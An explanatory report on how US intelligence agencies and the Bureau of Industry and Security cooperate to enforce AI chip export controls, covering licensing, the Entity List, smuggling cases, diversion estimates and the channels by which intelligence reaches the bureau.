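# How US intelligence agencies and the Bureau of Industry and Security work together on AI chip and model risks

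## Who controls exports of AI chips, and what do intelligence agencies have to do with it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, regulates exports of American goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its rules cover AI chips, the advanced processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has used those rules to limit China's access to the most powerful chips, though it has both tightened and loosened the limits over time.

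To enforce such rules, BIS may need information that people have good reason to hide, such as who really owns a trading company in Singapore or where a shipment of servers went after the first buyer signed for it. BIS has investigators and makes site visits, but it does not run spies or intercept messages. Agencies in the US intelligence community do that work. The community consists of 18 organisations under the Director of National Intelligence and does not include BIS. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for BIS and intelligence officials to work together on enforcing the chip rules.

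### What BIS is

Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Before that, the 1979 statute behind the bureau's regulations had lapsed, and the president's emergency economic powers kept them in force. The 2018 act is the permanent legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). The EAR set out which items need a BIS licence, and for which destinations, users and uses. The act also authorised BIS to conduct border searches and undercover operations, and to regulate certain activities of Americans abroad even when nothing is exported.

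The figures here on BIS's size and workload come from *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. Two parts of BIS matter for chips: Export Administration, which writes the rules and handles licence applications, and Export Enforcement, whose special agents investigate violations. In fiscal 2024 Export Enforcement had 247 funded posts and Export Administration had 218, one more than in 2013. Over roughly the same period, the number of licence applications BIS processed in a year rose from 24,782 to 37,943. Those applications cover everything BIS regulates, including some firearms. Most of BIS's growth came from a newer office with a separate mission, which deals with foreign threats to American communications and computing supply chains.

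BIS issues the licence, but the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may each review the application and recommend approval, denial or return without action. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee chaired by a career BIS official, who in most cases can decide regardless of the other members' advice. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, on which the intelligence community also has a seat, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president. In a January 2024 study critical of BIS, Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that fewer than 1% of applications processed in fiscal 2021 reached even the Operating Committee.

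The same staff's larger complaint was that BIS sits in the wrong department. Its job of stopping some exports conflicts with Commerce's purpose, which is in good part to increase them. Nazak Nikakhtar, who once ran the bureau as acting under secretary, told the staff that BIS saw itself "more as an export promotion agency rather than a national security regulatory body". As evidence, the staff also pointed out that in 2021 BIS approved nearly 90 percent of applications to export items on its control list to China. The conflict is real, but the approval rate doesn't show how often it changed a decision, because companies have little reason to apply for licences they expect to be refused. The 2021 figure also predates the chip controls.

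### Licences, lists and checks

A licence requirement means an exporter must get BIS's permission before shipping. The requirement can depend on the item, the country, the buyer and the use. For example, an exporter needs a licence to send Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to a customer in China. Since 19 November 2026, the exporter also needs one to send it to a Malaysian company in Malaysia, but not to an American company's data centre there if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. BIS also announces how it intends to judge applications. A "presumption of denial" means BIS will refuse a licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. In "case-by-case" review, BIS considers the application without presuming an outcome.

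The Entity List names foreign companies and people whom US officials reasonably believe to be involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or to pose a significant risk of becoming involved. The departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to a listed party, and BIS's general policy is to refuse. But in the first three months of 2022, according to House staff, BIS approved more than $23 billion worth of licences for Chinese companies on the list and denied only 8 percent of the applications. For some companies, including Huawei, it applied the presumption of denial only to selected goods. The Chinese AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek, both on the list, reportedly still gained access to advanced chips by renting from cloud providers and buying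 through subsidiaries.

The Unverified List, a milder measure, names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm. A reseller of AI servers might be added after US officials visit its registered address and find nobody who can account for the chips it bought.

A visit like that is called an end-use check. BIS does some checks before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and others after shipment, to see, for example, whether AI servers are still in the data centre the exporter named. It did 1,509 checks in 2023, covering all kinds of goods.

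Finally, a catch-all control can require a licence for items that would otherwise not need one, if the exporter knows of a forbidden use or user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) applied this to AI, warning that access to AI chips for training models could enable military-intelligence work or weapons of mass destruction in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and that such activities may therefore require a licence. This control depends heavily on what the exporter knows, and an exporter may know much less about a customer in China than a US intelligence analyst does.

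### The chip rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed licence requirements on exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, with a presumption of denial, and extended its reach to certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Some companies then designed chips that fell just short of the limits, as GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* recounts, and in October 2023 BIS revised the rules. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips; in May the Trump administration told BIS not to enforce it. The loosening went further in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* page records that in January BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review for China, on conditions such as independent testing in the United States, and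 that in July it approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a licence. Then came a turn the other way. With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, meaning the movement of chips to users or countries that BIS has not authorised. The same rule covers remote access, the use of chips over a network. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. (BIS now writes "super intelligence",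 or "SI", where it used to write "AI". The chips are the same.)

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), nevertheless sees a clear long-term trend towards broader controls. The newest controls are also harder for BIS to enforce. A shipping record may show that servers reached Malaysia, but it will not show who logs in to them or which parent company owns the customer.

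It is also somewhat unclear who makes the decisions. BIS announced that two other bodies had ordered and written the November rule: the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is the president's forum for security policy. It is unusual for a regulator to say this about its own rule, and it means that a decision issued under BIS's name may have been made elsewhere.

### The intelligence community, and BIS outside it

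Two of the 18 members, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), are independent. The other 16 sit inside six departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and most of them have little to do with chip exports. These are the ones that matter here:

- The CIA gathers intelligence from human sources abroad and analyses it together with material from elsewhere.
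- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence, which includes intercepted foreign communications.
- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) works with imagery and maps. A separate member, the National Reconnaissance Office, builds and operates the satellites.
- The FBI's Intelligence Branch directs intelligence work in an agency that also investigates crimes, so it has a foot on both sides of the line between spying and policing.
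- Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis receives and analyses foreign intelligence that bears on the department's work, including its efforts against money launderers and weapons proliferators.
- ODNI coordinates the others and the priorities they work to.

The descriptions draw on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Members of the IC*, an archived guide. None of these agencies is likely to see a whole smuggling operation. One may have a record of a payment, and another may have a record of a conversation or a picture of a building. Analysts have to combine these with company registers and trade data, which they call all-source analysis.

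Commerce, the department that houses BIS, has no member in the intelligence community. GAO counted six other departments that help BIS develop and enforce the chip rules: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury. The same six house the intelligence community's 16 departmental members. When Defense, Energy or State forms a view on a licence application, it can ask an intelligence office within its own department, but BIS, which makes the decision, has no such office in Commerce to ask.

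BIS is a customer of the intelligence community, and no report is off limits to it merely because it is not a member. Executive departments and law-enforcement bodies are normal consumers of intelligence, and the community's members have a duty to get timely reports to officials across the government who hold the right security clearances. But BIS depends on those members to decide what to write up, whom to send it to and how highly to classify it.

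The 18 members of the intelligence community also get money from Congress through the National Intelligence Program, and the Defense members receive separate military intelligence funding. BIS depends on its Commerce appropriation, which roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, to about $190 million. If the bureau spends more of that on analysts with clearances, or on secure rooms for them to work in, it has less for licensing officers and special agents.

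A customer is probably weakest in tasking, which means telling collectors what to look for. BIS can ask for intelligence on a freight forwarder it suspects, but it cannot order the NSA to collect it, and its request joins a queue with those of the White House and the armed forces. ODNI would be a natural place for a small customer to press its case, but it has had a disorderly year. *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that staff on loan from other agencies had apparently gone back to them. By November a new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some former employees to return, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

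### Why does enforcement fall short?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling had probably grown large enough to significantly damage the controls. The central question for a partnership with the intelligence agencies is whether enforcement fails because BIS knows too little, cannot use what other agencies know, or decides not to act.

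The most plausible of these explanations is that BIS lacks information. About 1,500 end-use checks a year have to cover every kind of controlled export, so a shell company with tidy paperwork can easily go unnoticed. If that is the main problem, collecting more intelligence on chip smuggling should help. It would help much less if the information already exists in a form that BIS cannot use. An intelligence report might name a front company, but its classification could keep it from the licensing officer reviewing the application, or from a prosecutor who would have to produce it in court.

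Public evidence also points to a failure to act, which should temper expectations of what more intelligence can do. The House staff cited 2021 research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that identified, without secret sources, 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the Chinese military. US export-control and sanctions lists named just 8 percent of them. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies even when the buyer is a subsidiary outside China. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* reported claims that BIS had not been enforcing a control it already had, and that such subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of chips in the meantime. If those claims are right, a lack of intelligence was hardly the problem, since the foreign subsidiaries of large Chinese technology companies are often publicly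 known.

Still, outsiders can easily mistake one kind of failure for another. An official who leaves a company off a list may have missed it, lost an argument with another department, or held back to protect an investigation. Lawmakers now face that difficulty with Megaspeed, the subject of a chip-diversion inquiry in Singapore. House Democrats are seeking records to establish whether US officials mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

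## What can intelligence reveal about chip smuggling that trade records cannot?

BIS learns most of what it knows about chip exports from the exporters. When AI servers leave the United States, the exporter files a declaration naming the buyer, the goods, their value and the destination. In a licence application, the exporter also states who will use the servers and for what. Companies also report suspicious customers or disclose their own violations, and employees and competitors send tips. US officials inspect in person only during end-use checks.

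The Bureau of Industry and Security began to receive more information in November 2026 under a new rule. It gets a licence application or a report for shipments to Malaysia and the four other countries where it sees a high risk of diversion. Exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must also find out whether anyone in China or another arms-embargoed country owns or controls their customers, even indirectly.

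BIS can learn much more from these records about the first delivery than about what happens next. Nvidia sells chips to companies that build servers, and the servers may then pass through several layers of distributors and resellers. The chips remain legally subject to BIS's controls throughout. As Morrison Foerster explains, a data centre's change of use can trigger the new licence requirement long after the original export, even if whoever now holds the chips had no part in that sale. If a dishonest reseller in that position doesn't apply for a licence, BIS has no filing to examine.

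Many servers never pass through the United States. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. The increase could reflect Malaysia's new data centres, smuggling or both. American export declarations can't show which, because they don't cover those shipments.

Exporters also have limited reason to investigate further. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) points out that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of the violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. Nvidia, however, says smuggling "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit".

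BIS can't make up for the limits of trade records with inspections. CNAS reported in June 2025 that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing also reportedly limited what BIS could investigate inside China, and BIS's analysts were working with outdated data tools.

### How far public records go

Trade records can reveal a large flow of goods. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings by an independent research group, describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap could have other causes, because two countries often record the same trade differently, for example when goods travel through a third port. Even if smuggling explains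 the whole gap, the totals don't show who the smugglers are.

Records of individual shipments name companies, but they capture far less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, well under 1% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS also found Chinese government records, covering six months, of universities and research institutes buying another 56 restricted chips. It counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so its totals almost certainly understate the trade.

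BIS therefore needs to learn who is behind the large flow, what they intend and when the next shipment will move. Secret intelligence could help with all three, though the kind that helps depends on how far along a diversion is.

### A diversion, step by step

A diversion often begins with a shell company that hides the real buyer. In a case that The Information reported and CNAS retold, a company in eastern China wanted to buy about 2,400 Nvidia H100s, then the most advanced AI chip on sale, for $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company in Malaysia with a website and an email address. The broker also rented space in a data centre to hold the chips temporarily, in case Nvidia came to inspect them. After some weeks the chips went to China. Exposing a shell company can take years, though setting one up can take days, according to former officials interviewed for *Improved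 Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

An export declaration for that sale would correctly name the Malaysian company as the buyer, but it wouldn't show who was behind the company. A new company with no customers can't raise $120 million by itself, and Treasury's intelligence analysts may be able to use payment data to trace whoever supplied the money. Corporate registers may also help, unless the listed directors are standing in for someone else. Who is behind the company can determine whether the sale was legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in its May guidance that the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they are located, dates from November 2023.

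Sometimes the buyer's cover is easy to see through. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that a supposed property company called Janford Realtor bought chips bound for China, and they say it had never completed a property deal (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026).

The buyer tells the supplier who will use the chips and where. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about this in transactions worth around $390 million (Fortune, 2025). A false end-user statement can look just like a true one, so investigators need to know what the parties said elsewhere. The NSA might intercept a message in which a broker discusses the real customer, or a CIA source might pass one on. Gerut (2026) used messages of this kind to describe smuggling in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech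 are being smuggled*. Such messages are especially valuable because they can show intent, while a missing server doesn't prove that its seller meant it to go missing.

The smugglers then send the servers on from the first country to China, sometimes through another country, a step called transshipment. Chinese sellers told reporters that they labelled shipments as tea or toys. In a Texas case, prosecutors allege that an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The sender had declared them as computer components for re-export to another Asian country.

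If smugglers mislabel a shipment of servers, the customs record will be false too. A human source in a warehouse or freight company may know which crates hold the servers and which flight they are on. Intercepted communications could reveal the same information if someone reads them before the plane leaves. Satellite imagery is much less useful at this stage because a crate of servers looks like any other crate.

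Smugglers may also have to get past an inspection. One of the five prosecutions concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. In August 2025 its compliance team counted 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. According to the indictment, a recording from that December showed Willy Sun, a broker from Taiwan, and several other people using a hair dryer to swap the servers' serial-number labels the day before Commerce Department officials were due to inspect. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia. A new indictment in December 2026 also alleges that the scheme used replicas to pass US inspections, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to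 China* (2026). If the allegations are true, even an official who visits the right building and counts the right number of servers can be fooled. An insider could have warned BIS, and the building's electricity use might also have exposed the dummies, since they didn't work.

Once smuggled chips are in China, dealers sell them fairly openly, because this is legal there. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips and servers on three Chinese online marketplaces, though it thought some were probably fake. The final buyer can be much harder to identify. If a military laboratory buys through a dealer and leaves no public procurement record, BIS would probably need an intercept or a human source to learn of the purchase.

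Alternatively, the chips may never go to China. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. They planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). An inspector visiting such a data centre would find every server in place and running, and the electricity use would look normal. Even an agency monitoring the network would miss data carried in on hard drives. The customer's identity would reveal the arrangement, and it might appear in a rental contract or payment, or be known to somebody who works in the building.

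That identity matters more under the November rule's remote-access control, which applies once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to more than roughly 760 H100s. But the exporter and BIS may not know who the customers are. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without knowing who the customers are, though it expresses hope that officials secretly have a credible estimate of how much China has. For the H200 chips that American companies may now sell to China under licence, the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register makes the recipient responsible for screening out unauthorised remote users, so BIS is relying on a company in China to check its own customers.

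It is hard to tell from public cases how often intelligence has exposed a diversion, because prosecutors rarely reveal that a tip came from an intelligence agency. The cases do show that recordings and insiders can uncover information that shipping papers conceal.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 AI chips into China during 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The 140,000 figure is the median from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks random values for each uncertain quantity and collects the results.

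The researchers calculated most of their estimate by multiplying the number of vendors selling controlled chips in China by the number of chips a typical vendor sold. They assumed that there were between 38 and 150 vendors and that a typical vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Middle values of about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month give 117,000 chips a year. The researchers also assumed a 20% chance that smugglers were using a second route at the same time, in which up to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips and sent at least 40% of them on to China.

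These inputs are weak. The number of vendors comes largely from online advertisements, but one vendor may run several shops or have nothing to sell, and a large smuggler may not advertise. The sales figures come from news reports, which are more likely to cover big orders. The researchers also said they had focused on how smuggling could succeed and had probably underestimated how difficult it is.

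Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a newer and larger estimate, with a median of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled by the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit measures computing power, so a chip more powerful than an H100 counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of the AI computing power in China. Epoch's count of 169,000 chips for 2024 is not far from CNAS's. Most of the rest comes from 2025, when Epoch thinks smugglers moved 280,000 chips, many of them newer and more powerful.

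Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It first added up publicly alleged diversions, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for allegations that might be wrong and for smuggling that nobody had noticed, which gave a median of 530,000. Separately, it estimated sales on the Chinese grey market and got 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the market estimate uses several of CNAS's assumptions. Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions come from the Super Micro prosecution and from a reported gap of 50,000 between the chips that Megaspeed imported and those that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips were diverted.

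The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that between 10% and 80% of it had come to light, and took 25% as its middle value, partly based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Intelligence could improve this estimate even without catching any smugglers. If analysts knew the full sales of several large dealers, they could check how much of that trade had appeared in press reports or court cases, instead of relying on detection rates for other crimes. This would not measure remote use, which Epoch's estimate leaves out.

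### A hypothetical: 500 servers and too little electricity

Suppose a reseller in Malaysia buys 500 servers, each with eight AI chips, for one data centre. The paperwork is in order, and delivery records show that all 500 arrived. A realistic maximum load for such a server is about 10.2 kilowatts (kW).

At 10.2 kW each, the 500 servers would draw 5.1 megawatts (MW) at full load. An analyst might learn from the local power company, or from satellite images of the transformers and cooling equipment, that the site has an electricity supply of only 2 MW. That is enough to run at most 196 of the servers at full load, so the reseller would have to explain the other 304, which contain 2,432 chips. In practice, the number of unexplained servers would be higher because the cooling system needs electricity too.

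CNAS lists unusually low power use, a lack of customers, and few maintenance requests among the warning signs of a sham cloud company. Epoch notes that prosecutors in the Super Micro case similarly argued that the company buying the servers had far too little capacity to store or use them.

The reseller may still be honest. It might be storing 304 servers in a warehouse while it waits for a larger grid connection, or it might have moved them to a second site or sold them to a legitimate customer. It could also run all 500 by limiting each to 4 kW, although a buyer would need a good reason to run so many expensive chips at less than 40% of full power. BIS could ask for the missing servers' serial numbers and locations, then check the answer against the power company's records or the second site's lease.

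The calculation also can't rule out violations involving the 196 servers that stayed. If they contain H100s, they have about twice the computing power that triggers the November rule's remote-access control. Chinese companies could be renting all of them, and the electricity supply would still look adequate.

### Why a flag is not proof

An unexplained power gap is a sign that an order deserves a closer look. How much BIS should do about it depends on how many honest orders would have the same kind of gap.

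In another invented example, 5% of 1,000 orders are diversions. A flag catches 80% of the diversions but also wrongly marks 10% of the honest orders.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diversions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest orders | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged orders, or about 30%, are diversions. The flag catches 80% of diversions, but it also catches 10% of legitimate orders, which are so much more common that they make up the other 95 flagged orders. If only 1% of all orders were diversions, just 8 of 107 flagged orders would be. Nobody has published the real figures for AI chips.

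If BIS refused a licence for every flagged order, it would stop 40 diversions and turn away 95 honest customers. That would be better than approving them all if preventing one diversion is worth more than losing about 2.4 honest sales, and an official who thinks the chips could help China's military may well believe it is. BIS can refuse a licence without the proof that a criminal court would require. But honest buyers who are refused may turn to other suppliers, and their governments may become less willing to help with inspections.

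Ordering a check is usually the better first response. BIS would need 135 checks to examine every flagged order, rather than the 1,000 needed to examine every order, and most of the honest buyers could receive their chips afterward. Even 135 is a lot for a bureau that conducts only about 1,500 checks a year. A check also warns a smuggler that BIS is suspicious, and the alleged dummy servers suggest that passing one is weak evidence of honesty. BIS can hold a shipment while it investigates, as it did with deliveries to the buyer in the Super Micro case well before the indictment became public.

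A second source of information would make refusal much easier to defend. Suppose BIS also receives payment data that is as accurate as the first flag and whose errors are independent of the first flag's. This data would also flag 32 of the 40 diversions already flagged and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 honest orders already flagged. About 77% of the orders with both flags would then be diversions, compared with 30% for one flag. But 18 of the original 50 diversions would lack at least one flag, so BIS could not safely approve every order without both. The improvement also depends on the two sources being separate. If a tip about the electricity supply and a report about the payments both came from the same former employee, the second would add much less.

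## By what channels does intelligence reach the export-control bureau today?

Intelligence about a smuggler affects chip exports only when it reaches someone who can act on it, such as an official who can refuse a licence, a committee that can put a company on the Entity List, or agents and prosecutors who can bring charges. It can reach them through five channels: a group of analysts inside BIS, the review of licence applications, the committee that controls the Entity List, a coordination center for investigators, and joint teams that work on criminal cases. Regulations set deadlines and voting rules for the licence review and the Entity List, but the other three channels are much less formal.

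To see how these channels work, suppose the NSA intercepts messages between a broker in Kuala Lumpur and a company in Shenzhen. The messages show that a Malaysian trading company, which has ordered 64 AI servers from an American manufacturer, is secretly buying them for the Shenzhen company. An NSA analyst writes a top-secret report that includes the messages. A second version, at the lower "secret" level, omits them and includes only the conclusion that the trading company is probably a front.

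### The analysts inside BIS

BIS has its own analysts who can receive such a report. They work in the Office of Enforcement Analysis, part of Export Enforcement, and must hold or be eligible for the highest security clearances. BIS's *Office of Enforcement Analysis (OEA)* page describes three divisions that might use the NSA's report. The Strategic Intelligence Division runs the Information Triage Unit, which gathers all-source information about foreign buyers for BIS and the other departments that review licences. The International Operations Division chooses which buyers officials should visit. The Investigative Analysis Division develops leads for special agents and works with intelligence agencies and others to identify smuggling networks.

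The NSA may send BIS the report on its own initiative, or a licence application may prompt a BIS analyst to look for information on the trading company. Christian Chung, a former intelligence officer, writes in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (2025) that BIS relies on one-off intelligence products that arrive in emails, briefing books and calls, and that the Triage Unit is underused.

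BIS writes up what it knows about a foreign company in a Bona Fides Information Report. In this case, its analysts might combine the NSA's secret version with the trading company's registration and past shipments. According to GAO, the reports are meant to let all the departments involved judge the risk that a company will misuse or divert American goods. BIS stores them on a classified website with a searchable archive going back to 2016. Officials in other departments need BIS's approval to use the site, and they don't always know that a report exists.

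The analysts can also suggest a visit to the trading company before BIS decides on the licence, but such visits are rare. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, but only 54 took place before a licence decision, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so for nearly all of them officials had to judge the buyer from documents and whatever intelligence they had.

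### Licence review

The manufacturer needs a licence to send the servers to a Malaysian company, so it applies to BIS. President Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls* (Executive Order 12981, 1995) sets out the basic procedure, and BIS's *Part 750* of the EAR gives the detailed rules. Part 750 requires BIS to consider how reliable each party is and to "review any available intelligence information". As written, this obliges the licensing officer to look at intelligence BIS can get, but doesn't oblige any intelligence agency to search its files or collect more.

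If the departments disagree at every stage, the timetable looks like this:

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to Defense, Energy and State | 9 | 9 |
| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
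| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| The cabinet-level Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

Most applications never get past the second step. BIS reported an average processing time of 62 days in 2025, about the same as in 2024. But the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that processing slowed between the start of 2025 and June 2026, partly because of staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

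The clock on a licence review stops in several cases, such as while the applicant answers questions or officials visit the buyer, but it keeps running while an intelligence agency prepares a reply. If an NSA report arrives after BIS has approved the sale, BIS can revoke the licence without notice, but that will be little help if the servers have already reached China.

A department that wants BIS to refuse a licence must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If it doesn't do so within 30 days, it counts as having no objection under the rules. A Defense official who has read the top-secret report must therefore connect the intelligence to a rule, such as the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent, rather than write only that the buyer looks suspicious.

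Suppose Defense recommends denial and State, which hasn't seen the NSA's report, recommends approval. The application then goes to the Operating Committee. Before the committee meets, BIS sends the departments relevant information by classified email, so State may learn why Defense objected.

This is also the first stage where the rules give the intelligence community a seat. Under the 1995 order, a representative of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center sits on both the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee. The order also put the Director of Central Intelligence, who then led both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, on the Review Board. None of these seats comes with a vote. A CIA representative might explain how far to trust the intercepted messages, but the chair decides and doesn't have to follow the majority.

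In fiscal 2019, the Operating Committee received 380 disputed applications, and the chair decided 179 without agreement among the departments, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee staff. In 23 of those cases, the chair went against the majority. Departments took only 18 cases to the next level of review.

But so few applications reach the Operating Committee that the CIA's seat there matters less than it may seem. Intelligence on the other applications has to come through BIS's own analysts or a department that reviews the application. If none of them knows about the NSA's report, they may all agree to approve the sale, and there will be no meeting at which a CIA representative could object.

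In the invented case, the chair decides to refuse the licence. BIS must tell the manufacturer within five days, cite the legal basis, and give its specific reasons as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The letter might cite an unacceptable risk of diversion without mentioning the messages. The manufacturer then has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the denial becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the manufacturer has another 45 days to appeal. If the dispute reaches a court, a separate provision listed in BIS's *Interactive EAR* allows the bureau to protect national security information.

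The denial stops this sale, but the trading company can try another supplier. If that supplier applies for a licence, BIS will already have a report on the buyer. But a dishonest reseller probably won't apply, and an honest one outside the United States may not realise anything is wrong. The government would have to name the company publicly to warn them both.

### The Entity List committee

The End-User Review Committee votes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes Defense, Energy, State and, where appropriate, Treasury. No intelligence agency is a member, so one of these departments has to turn the NSA's report into a proposal.

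CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the committee's rules checked in August 2026, sets out the procedure. Any member can send a proposal to the chair, who passes it to the others. They must vote within 30 days of receiving it unless they all agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a company, but not to remove one or change its entry. A department that loses can appeal to the same higher bodies that settle licence disputes, and ultimately to the president. If the four regular members split evenly, the proposal goes to those higher bodies automatically.

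The 30 days begin only when the chair circulates the proposal. House staff complained that only the chair can bring a listing to a vote, which gives Commerce considerable influence over timing even though it has just one vote on the result.

The committee needs only reasonable cause to list a company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) set that standard in a rule that also widened the grounds for listing. Defense might therefore give the other members the secret version of the NSA's report and BIS's own report on the trading company. If three departments find the reports convincing, the committee can list the company.

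A vote to list the company also counts as every department's permission to publish, so the notice BIS drafts doesn't go through the usual further review by other departments. The public explanation can be very short. When BIS listed 32 companies and other parties in September 2025, its stated reasons included getting around the controls on China, supplying Russia and evading end-use checks, Export Compliance Daily reported. For the Malaysian trading company, the notice might give its name and address, the licence requirement, and a sentence saying that it bought American technology for a company in China. Exporters would know to stop selling to it but wouldn't learn how the government found out.

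The trading company would have little chance of seeing the evidence either. It can ask the committee to remove it from the Entity List, but the reply only has to state the decision and say that it is final. Congress has also exempted the list from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies' decisions in court. In January 2024, House staff knew of no Chinese company that had beaten the government in court over a listing. These rules protect intelligence sources but also make mistakes harder to correct. If the NSA had confused the trading company with another firm of the same name, the company might struggle to find out why officials suspected it.

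The committee can also have BIS send an "is informed" letter, a less public option that tells a particular company it needs a licence for certain sales. Such a letter could stop a known supplier from shipping to the front company, and the government wouldn't have to make its suspicions public. It wouldn't warn suppliers unknown to BIS.

BIS added 142 names to the Entity List in 2025, compared with 465 in fiscal 2023. The fall doesn't show that BIS received less intelligence, because the number also depends on policy. A single political decision, such as a response to a war or a trade negotiation, can affect many listings at once.

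### The coordination center

A criminal investigation can begin while agencies are still discussing the licence and the listing. Several agencies could open one, including BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which investigates smuggling for the Department of Homeland Security. President Obama created the Export Enforcement Coordination Center in 2010, through Executive Order 13558, to keep their work from conflicting.

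Homeland Security runs and funds the center. The order gives it a liaison from the intelligence community and makes it a channel through which intelligence and law-enforcement agencies share information about possible violations. The center is also supposed to be a main point of contact between investigators and the officials who issue licences, and to help keep government-wide enforcement statistics, according to the order's text on govinfo.

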